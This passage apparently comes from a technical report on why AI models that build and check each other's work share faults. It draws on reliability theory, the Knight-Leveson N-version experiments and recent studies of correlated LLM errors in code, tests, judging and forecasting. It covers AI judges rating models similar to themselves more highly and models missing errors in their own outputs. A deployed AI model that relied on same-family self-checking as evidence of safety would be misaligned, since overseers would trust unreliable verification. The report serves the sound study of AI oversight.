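| Chance of missing a fault of a hard kind | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of missing a fault of any other kind | 2% | 30% |
| Average over all kinds | 9.8% | 30% |
| Undetected faults per kind | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| Share of the developer's actual faults missed | 45% | 30% |

On a benchmark with one planted fault of every kind, the related tester would miss about a third as many faults as the unrelated tester. It does worse than the unrelated tester on the real component because 55% of the faults the developer makes are of the hard kinds. With 200 kinds of fault, the developer would make about 20 faults, of which the related tester would miss nine and the unrelated tester six. About 98% of the faults the related tester misses are of the hard kinds, so other models from the same family would probably miss them too.

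However, a related tester can be the better choice, despite its positive covariance. If it misses a share m of the hard faults, it leaves 0.055m + 0.0009 undetected faults per kind, which is below the outsider's 0.030 when m is under about 53%. For example, a related tester that misses 40% of the hard faults leaves 0.023. An assessor therefore needs to know how well the tester finds the faults this particular developer makes. Neither the tester's average score on a standard list of faults nor its independence alone measures this.

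The benefit of running the related tester again depends on whether its misses vary between sessions. If each session has an independent 80% chance of missing a hard fault, two runs leave 0.035 and three leave 0.028, slightly better than one run of the unrelated tester. But an 80% miss rate may also mean that the tester always misses four-fifths of the kinds of hard fault and always finds the rest, in which case any number of runs leaves at least 0.044. One run of each tester leaves 0.013 in both cases, as long as the unrelated tester's misses really are independent.

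### Evidence from railway signalling

Littlewood and colleagues used the same reasoning as Eckhardt and Lee to prove that repeating one technique brings diminishing returns. A fault that survives one application is probably hard for that technique to detect, so it will probably survive the next. If two techniques have negative covariance, combining them leaves fewer faults than if they were independent.

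One experiment used two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. Computer science students learned the principles of signalling, then half trained in reading the code and half in testing what the program did. The analysis covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers. One fault was missed by 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers.

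| Faults expected to remain | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code checking twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if the methods were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixture does best on both programs, even though the covariance on Program 1 is slightly positive. A second method can therefore be worth adding without being fully independent. But for a hypothetical program with a larger share of the faults that code checkers tend to miss, the same data suggest that testing twice would be very slightly better than testing once and checking the code once.

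These percentages are calculated from the individual miss rates, since no program went through two rounds of checking. The calculation assumes that, for any given fault, whether one person misses it is independent of whether another does. Students working alone in a laboratory should come close to meeting this assumption. Littlewood and colleagues ran the simulation partly because real signalling contractors did not keep the two methods separate.

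An AI developer and tester can easily violate the assumption. If the testing copy reads the developing copy's notes explaining why a missed sign doesn't count, it becomes more likely to let that fault through than ψ implies. Separate sessions with no shared notes would restore the assumption but would not reduce the covariance, because the same things would still be hard for both copies.

Reading code and running tests also may not be as different for an AI model as they were for the students. Both tasks depend on how the model interprets the requirement, so one misinterpretation could affect both.

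The formula counts faults, but some faults cause failures far more often than others. In one database of problems with large IBM systems, a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A reliability estimate therefore has to weight each kind of fault by how often it causes a failure. In their reliability calculations, Littlewood and colleagues also assume that the developer repairs every detected fault perfectly. But if the AI model that develops the component misunderstands snow, it could "repair" a missed sign by changing the label.

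Debugging makes each version more reliable, but even good repairs may make two versions more alike. Popov and Littlewood (2004) studied this trade-off in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*.

### Cases the generator never produces

So far the formulas have dealt with cases that a tester might miss. Cases that the generator never produces need a different calculation.

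Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which looks for defects so that someone can fix them, from operational testing, which estimates how reliable the program is. Operational test cases have to follow the same distribution as real use. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses has only a 1% chance of completing 4,600 random uses without a failure. So after about 4,600 tests without a failure, Littlewood and colleagues would allow 99% confidence that the failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000. They add that a result from one environment cannot predict reliability in another.

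Suppose 1% of the cases a detector handles on the road are snow-covered signs, and the test generator never produces one. The detector fails on 40% of these signs and on 0.1% of all other cases. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.5%.

A tester who runs 10,000 generated cases will see about 10 failures, and the standard calculation then gives a 95% upper bound of 0.17% on the failure rate. That calculation is correct for the kind of cases the generator produces, but the true failure rate on the road is three times the rate in those cases. With a million generated cases, the tester would see about 1,000 failures, and the upper bound would drop to about 0.105%, even further below the true rate.

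Randomly chosen cases from the road can reveal failures in the snowy region that no number of generated cases could. Each has a 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%, chance of being such a failure. The chance that n cases include at least one is 1 − 0.996ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at n = 748. Only 299 cases are needed for a 95% chance of including a snow-covered sign, whether or not it causes a failure.

A sample of 748 cases is enough to discover the problem but gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If four cases fail, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 1.2%. This bound assumes that the labels are correct and that the cases are a random sample of real use, so it would not be valid for cases taken from a single week of driving in July.

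Generated tests can still support a weaker claim. Let r be the share of real cases that the generator cannot produce, and b the upper bound on the failure rate from the generated tests. If the generator matches reality on all other cases, the true failure rate is at most r + (1 − r) × b, even if the component fails on every case the generator misses. With r at 1% and b at 0.17%, the limit is 1.17%. To claim a failure rate below 0.5%, the developer would need to show that the generator misses less than about 0.33% of real cases. This is a question of representativeness in EASA's sense, and the developer cannot answer it from the generator's own output.

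### Arguments with two legs

Safety cases often support one claim with different kinds of evidence, such as a mathematical proof and a set of tests. Engineers call each line of evidence a leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood compared this approach to design diversity in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. The hope is that one leg will hold if the other is unsound. Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much confidence a second leg adds when both could fail for a common reason, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*.

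Littlewood and Wright use the example of a claim that a system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is a proof that the program meets its specification, and the other is a run of thousands of tests that the program passes. The proof may be worthless if the specification is wrong, as may the tests if the oracle is wrong. Littlewood and Wright make the pessimistic assumption that any program will pass a proof against a wrong specification, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure. They then calculate the probability that the claim is false even though both legs have succeeded.

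In one version, an expert believes that the specification has an 80% chance of being right. Nobody can prove a faulty program correct against a right specification. If the specification is wrong, there is an 80% chance that the program has faults, so the expert begins with a 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, chance of a faulty program that will pass the proof. The program then passes 4,602 tests. What this adds depends on whether the oracle is wrong in the same situations as the specification:

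- If the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, only 18% of those faulty programs survive the tests, and very few of the survivors are bad enough to break the claim. The remaining doubt is 0.00022.
- If the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong, all of the faulty programs survive, and 37% of them break the claim. The remaining doubt is 0.098.

The second figure is more than 400 times the first. It equals the doubt that would remain with the proof alone, so the 4,602 tests have not reduced that doubt.

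A project that uses one model family is near the bad end of this range, because a model that interprets "any stop sign" as "any legible stop sign" will probably label its images according to the same interpretation. The safety case would then show a proof and a clean test record that both depend on that interpretation.

Less extreme cases give results in between. In one, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together reduce it to 0.045, whereas multiplying the doubts would give 0.014. In another, the specification and the oracle each have an 80% chance of being right, but there is a 10% chance that both are wrong, compared with 4% if they were independent. The tests alone leave a doubt of 0.074, and adding the proof only reduces it to 0.062.

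Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can lower confidence in a claim. In one example, more than 10,000 tests without a failure raise confidence to 0.9996, and adding a successful proof then reduces it to 0.967. Because a wrong specification lets everything pass, a successful proof is itself a slight sign that the specification is wrong, which casts doubt on the oracle. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, since a broken oracle would also explain the clean record. These results depend on the pessimistic assumptions and on rather odd starting beliefs, and Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts would hold such beliefs. But the reasoning applies to any tester that might be unable to detect the faults it is looking for, so a perfect score from a copy of the model that built the component is weaker evidence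 than the same score from a tester known to catch that model's mistakes.

Littlewood and Wright's calculation leaves out one way AI generation could make the legs dependent. It assumes that the test inputs perfectly represent real use, which they call unrealistic even for conventional software. When one model family also generates the inputs, the tests may not include any snow-covered signs, and even a correct oracle would then not reveal failures on them.

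## How often separate programmers and separate models make the same mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than by chance, but only experiments can measure how much more often. Researchers have run these experiments on human programmers since the 1980s, and more recently on AI models. The human results are a fair baseline for AI, because two engineers also make some of the same mistakes.

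### Twenty-seven programmers

In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986) gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which tests radar points against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a shared set might have filtered out the same common faults from every program.

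Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases. They compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 outputs was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of cases.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and on two of those cases eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed count was about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

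Programmers at different universities still made the same mistakes. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one California program failed in all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would have been expected to fail together less than once.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One of these faults concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed, but every time the second program failed, the first did too.

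Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment. They objected that the programmers were students, that the program was small, and that the experiment had not required a strict development process or enough testing. They also said that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the critics had ever tested their programs for statistical independence. The critics' published failure rates were also higher than Knight and Leveson's. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, later collected the same type of data on 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

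The objection about size is stronger. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and many faults in large systems arise in the connections between parts. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result might not extend to other programs.

They also did not conclude that separate programs are useless. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. The published counts imply that groups of three would have failed on about 0.0001% of cases if failures had been independent. Having different people write the programs therefore helped a lot, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent.

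Testers may also make the same mistakes as programmers. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused failures the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense, because people who create test data are likely to make the same errors as people who write programs.

No experiment of this kind could be large enough for the most critical aircraft functions. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such high reliability. The American aviation authority's standard in practice means no more than one failure in a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. By contrast, the York stop-sign detector may miss 5% of signs, so joint failures at that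 level would be frequent enough to count.

### The same specification for AI models

In 2026, Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents, which are AI models with tools for writing and running code. They made 69 attempts, using five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight attempts produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in a million cases.

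The programs failed together on 3.7 times as many cases as independence predicts, compared with about ten times for the students' programs in 1986. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, makes the excess look milder because it accounts for most of the predicted number. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, independence predicts about five common failures, but there were 419.

In 210 pairs of programs, both programs failed at least once, and in 121 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same cases. Most of this overlap came from one geometric mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by several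 companies' agents.

Voting also reduced failures here, from an average of 387 per million cases for one program to 131 for groups of three. The worst group of three failed 419 times per million, so voting removed the effect of the one very poor program but left the shared mistake in place. The students' programs failed more often individually than the AI agents' programs, about 700 times per million, but gained more from voting, with groups of three failing only about 40 times. This comparison covers only one specification and is rough because the two experiments generated their test cases differently.

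Ron and colleagues ran each combination of agent, model and language once, so they could not measure how similar repeated runs of the same combination were. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues did take repeated samples in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). They had twelve models, including some small and older ones, write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, and they took the correct outputs from solutions written by people.

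Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much a vote among programs would improve reliability if failures were independent, and what share of that improvement a real vote achieved. A vote among three programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of it, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. With five programs, the figures were 44% and 24%. No combination of models did better than the best single model.

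Varying the instructions made little difference. The models were asked simply to write the program, to reason step by step, or to find an unconventional solution. A vote among programs written under mixed instructions achieved 44% of the ideal improvement, compared with 41% for programs written under identical ones. This suggests that a company may gain little independence by running one copy of a model as "developer" and another as "verifier", although no model in this experiment was told to look for another's faults.

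The overlap in failures averaged 3.4 standard deviations above chance on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, and 2.0 on ordinary inputs. At least part of this difference arises because there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the measure grows with the number of tests.

The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were laid out on it. A count of common failures can therefore understate how many misconceptions the programs share.

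### Agreement on wrong answers

Analysing faulty programs takes a lot of work, but multiple-choice questions make it easy to compare hundreds of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For a third data set, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairings.

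For pairs of models on the two leaderboards, Kim and colleagues counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

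A developer who checks one model's answers against another's at least knows to review the questions on which they disagree. But on the Helm questions that both models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so the comparison would give no warning in those cases. This figure does not reflect how often both models are wrong.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models adds to its agreement, with the other features held fixed:

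- On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6.
- On Helm, sharing a developer added 2.2 points.
- Accuracy mattered on both. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimates imply an extra 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm.

On Helm, two good models from different companies tended to agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same company. Different company names also don't ensure that two models are independent. A Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

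The researchers also used models as judges, with each judge's own answers serving as the answer key for other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. This overstatement was particularly large for some models from the judge's own company. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A model that builds a component and also labels the data used to verify it is in the same position as these judges.

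### A measure that allows for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, that allows for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option a third of the times both were wrong, or on 1.3% of all questions. The two models would therefore give the same answer on 65.3% of the questions by chance.

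Suppose both models are right on 72 questions and both wrong on 12, and they choose the same wrong option on nine of those 12. Observed agreement is (72 + 9) / 100, or 81%, and CAPA is (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.45. CAPA is 1 if the models always give the same answer, and 0 if they agree only as often as independent models with the same accuracy would. Two independent models that are each 95% accurate would agree on 90% of questions and still score 0.

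The full version also accounts for the models' confidence. For each question, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. It then averages these sums over all questions.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models.

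Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After allowing for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues caution that these are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the bias would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

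### How many independent opinions a group is worth

A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of independent opinions. Suppose n forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. For m independent forecasters it would be σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

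Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.77, or about 1.3. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters.

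The formula applies to the average of several numerical estimates, when their errors have roughly equal variances and correlations. It does not cover a bias that all the forecasters share, which averaging leaves unchanged. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. The formula also does not give the chance that a majority vote is wrong, or that a tester misses a developer's fault.

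The 0.77 correlation is also weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it appears. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The same outcome is subtracted from every forecast, so the errors correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two people each picked their forecasts at random between 0 and 1, and half the questions turned out "yes", their errors would have a correlation of 0.75. The human figures come from earlier work and are comparable only if that work measured errors the same way. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old by now.

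Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided the problem of the shared outcome by scoring each answer as right or wrong. Nine models from seven families judged how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The answer that most of 100 people gave for a pair counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. A second calculation that does not assume equal correlations gave the same result. Across three sets of questions, the models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent models, and human annotators to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators.

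All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In a safety case, unanimous labels from several AI models can therefore look much more certain than they are.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

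*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Once a model's average error on each question was subtracted, the remaining errors in its separate runs had almost no correlation. This supports the assumption that separate sessions are independent for any given input. The average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. More runs would therefore cancel a model's random errors but not the errors it makes on every run, many of which other models share.

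### When every model fails

The average correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. Every pair then has the same correlation, but all three models could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. The first happens if exactly one model or all three miss each question, and the second if exactly two models or none do.

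*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) directly measured how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. It tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, though with so few such problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. On programming tasks, all the models failed together 7.9% of the time.

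All of these models got those problems wrong, so neither voting among their answers nor choosing one of them could have produced a correct answer. A developer who adds more AI checkers therefore needs to know how often all of them fail on the same case.

### Same family and different families

Four comparisons show how much it helps to use models from different sources. In every row, a higher figure means more shared error.

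| Test | Measure | Same source | Different sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 models, mixed questions | Error correlation | 0.53 (same family) | 0.46 |
| 15 models, hard questions | Error correlation | 0.40 (same family) | 0.38 |
| Programming-contest problems | Share of the ideal benefit that a vote of three fails to deliver | 73% (same model) | 56% |
| Anti-missile specification | Pairs that fail on identical cases, where both fail at least once | 65% (same coding agent) | 55% |

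The first two rows come from a smaller group of models that Chen also tested. In both rows, switching to another family reduced shared errors only slightly. Among the 15 small models that made numerical estimates, pairs from the same family were not detectably more correlated than other pairs. The difference was larger on the contest problems, probably because the comparison there was between repeated samples of one model and mixtures of models. A developer who tests with a different company's model can expect some improvement over using a second copy of the same model, but most of the shared error is likely to remain.

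### Hard questions or shared training

Models might make the same mistakes because some questions are hard for everyone, or because the models were trained on similar material. The cause matters for verification because a human checker would probably struggle with the hard questions too, but may easily spot a mistake that comes from the models' training.

The 1986 experiment shows that difficulty alone can cause many shared errors. Unlike copies of a model, the students had no shared parameters, yet their programs failed on the same cases. In a questionnaire, the students also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. Knight and Leveson suggested that faults may also be shared because compilers and ordinary tests catch the unusual mistakes first, leaving mostly those that many people make.

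Difficulty seems to explain only part of the overlap in AI models' mistakes. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each pair of sentences. On the main set of questions, the nine-model vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than a vote of independent models would have been. Difficulty accounted for 7% of that shortfall, or 13.5% when measured on a finer scale. On all three sets, at least 66% of the shortfall remained unexplained. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. But some questions that people find easy may be hard for AI models, and Kohli's measure would not count them as difficult.

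Shared training is a plausible explanation for much of the rest. Spiro suggests three possible sources: companies train on much of the same public internet, use similar methods to adjust models to human preferences, and build on the same basic architecture. None of these experiments separates the effects of these three. If training on the same text is the main cause, that would explain why switching to another company's model helps so little.

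Some apparent errors come from the answer key. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, but in six of these the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, but they may make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve. In the numerical estimates by small models, the researchers flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing these questions barely changed the result.

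Faulty answer keys might help explain why more accurate models appeared more alike to Kim and Goel. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models had more distinct failures. The weaker models shared simple faults that the stronger ones avoided. For example, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that timed out because they used the same inefficient method. The studies also measured different things. Kim and Goel looked at whether models chose the same wrong option, while Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether programs failed the same test. It would be unsafe to assume that better models will be more or less independent on a particular engineering task.

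### From exam questions to engineering defects

When a multiple-choice question has only three wrong options, two mistaken models will often agree by accident, whereas two faulty programs can produce different outputs, which reveals the error. But the options can also help a model find the right answer. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them, more than with the options. A panel of AI models graded those answers, so the figure may include some shared grading errors.

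Labelling is close to a multiple-choice task. If the only question is whether an image contains a stop sign, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer, so comparing their answers will not reveal the error. The important figure is then how often both are wrong. This depends on the images, so a correlation measured on legal questions or sentence pairs cannot predict whether two models will both overlook a sign under snow.

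Unlike someone taking an exam, a tester has to choose the questions. Two models might answer a question about a snow-covered sign differently, yet both omit snow from a list of driving conditions because nobody asked about it. None of these experiments measured such omissions. The programming studies come closest to engineering work, but they gave every model a complete specification and used test cases that the models under study didn't write.

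The measurements justify expecting each project to demonstrate independence between its AI models. Correlations from other tasks can suggest a reasonable starting assumption, but the assessor needs results for the project's own generating model and checker, on cases that include rare ones such as snow-covered signs.

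## Experiments in which one model does the work and checks it

The models compared so far worked apart from each other. In practice, a tester often works in the same conversation as the developer or reads the developer's code first. Mistakes can then also spread through shared context, which is any text available to both the developing copy and the checking copy, such as code, notes or earlier conversation. Shared training is whatever the model learned before either copy started work. A company can easily remove shared context by opening a new session. Removing shared training requires at least a different model, and even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

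### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured what happens when a model writes tests for its own faulty program. They used five models and three sets of Python problems: HumanEval+ (164 tasks), MBPP (974 introductory tasks) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks, many of which need outside libraries). Each model wrote ten programs per task. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave at least one wrong output, and dropped any that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, because those faults would be easy to find. If several programs remained for a task, the researchers chose the one that failed the fewest tests.

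The same model then wrote unit tests, which run the program on some input and compare the output with an expected value. The tests found about 14% of the faults when the conversation already contained the task and the faulty program, presented as the model's own reply, and 25% when a fresh session contained only the task description.

Konstantinou and colleagues also showed the model both the description and the code in a fresh session, and tried three prompting techniques with the code in view. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason before it writes the tests. Chain-of-verification has it check its finished tests and correct them. The third has it summarise the code first. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement fell below a fresh session with only the description.

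| Model | Same conversation | Fresh session with code | Chain of thought | Chain of verification | Summary first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.8 |

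All these differences are statistically significant. The first two columns have almost the same average (12.7 and 13.2 points), so the harm seems to come from seeing the code, wherever it appears. A company that gives its verifier a new session but then pastes in the code gains very little. When the models could see the code, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points, which could be due to chance. The models apparently inferred what the program should do mostly from what it did.

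Writing more tests did not make up for this. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults. Even when the researchers made the MBPP descriptions vaguer, tests written from them alone found 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the code in view.

The programs and most of the models were small, and the researchers selected hard faults. The 14% and 25% are therefore useful for comparing the two arrangements, but not for estimating how many faults either would find in a real project.

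### Triggering a fault and detecting it

Line coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, would not have revealed the problem, because it averaged 96.8% for tests written in the same conversation and 97.4% for tests written from the description alone.

A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program's output differ from the correct program's. It detects the fault only if it also fails on the faulty program and passes on the correct one, which requires a correct expected value.

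For example, suppose the requirement is to write a number of seconds as hours, minutes and seconds, leaving out any part that is zero. The model misreads this and leaves out only zeros at the start. It then copies the misreading into its tests:

| Seconds | Correct output | Faulty program's output | Expected value in the test | Fault triggered? | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59s | 59s | 59s | No | Pass |
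| 3,661 | 1h 1m 1s | 1h 1m 1s | 1h 1m 1s | No | Pass |
| 3,600 | 1h | 1h 0m 0s | 1h 0m 0s | Yes | Pass |

The third input is the one a good tester would choose, but the test passes because its expected value contains the same mistake as the program. If the test had expected "1h", it would have detected the fault. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, report a real case in which models that did not know the rule about zeros expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repair step then changed programs to produce that output.

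Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, although they often triggered the fewest. Better inputs, the number of tests and their coverage cannot explain this result, so the likely explanation is that the other tests had wrong expected values. The researchers did not check those values directly.

A companion study, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026), found a much wider gap between triggering and detecting faults. It collected 6,066 hard faults from five models. The generated tests triggered between 32% and 39% of them, depending on how the researchers selected the tests, and detected 1% to 2%. Having a model write the expected values from the task description, with the code hidden, improved detection by only about 6.6% on average, because the model still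 got many of the values wrong.

Models also write wrong expected values for correct programs. In *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025) counted 151 errors in tests written by three older models, and 64% of the errors were failed assertions. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) points out that coverage tools can count the lines a test runs before its assertion fails, so wrong expectations do not show up in coverage. A wrong expectation about a correct program makes the test fail, which prompts someone to look, but a wrong expectation that matches a fault in the program lets the test pass.

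### Errors in a model's own reply

Developers often skip separate tests and ask the model to look over its answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested how a model responds to the same error in two places. In one version the error was in the user's message, and in the other it was in the model's own reply. Tsui counted how often the model still reached the right answer, and defined the blind spot as:

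1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

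The model and the error are the same in both versions, so this gap comes from context. Tsui links it to training examples, which rarely show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to make most of these corrections. Reasoning models, which often stop to re-check their work, should be less affected.

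Tsui inserted most of these errors artificially. When Tsui showed models errors that they had made and left uncorrected, but presented the errors as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result matters more for verification than the results on inserted errors, because a checking copy has to find mistakes that the same model really makes. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the errors they missed.

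A small study gives only weak support for reviewing work in a fresh session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than a second review in the original session (21.7%). But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not statistically different from the fresh session's score after Song excluded one run with unverifiable records.

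### Agents that see each other's work

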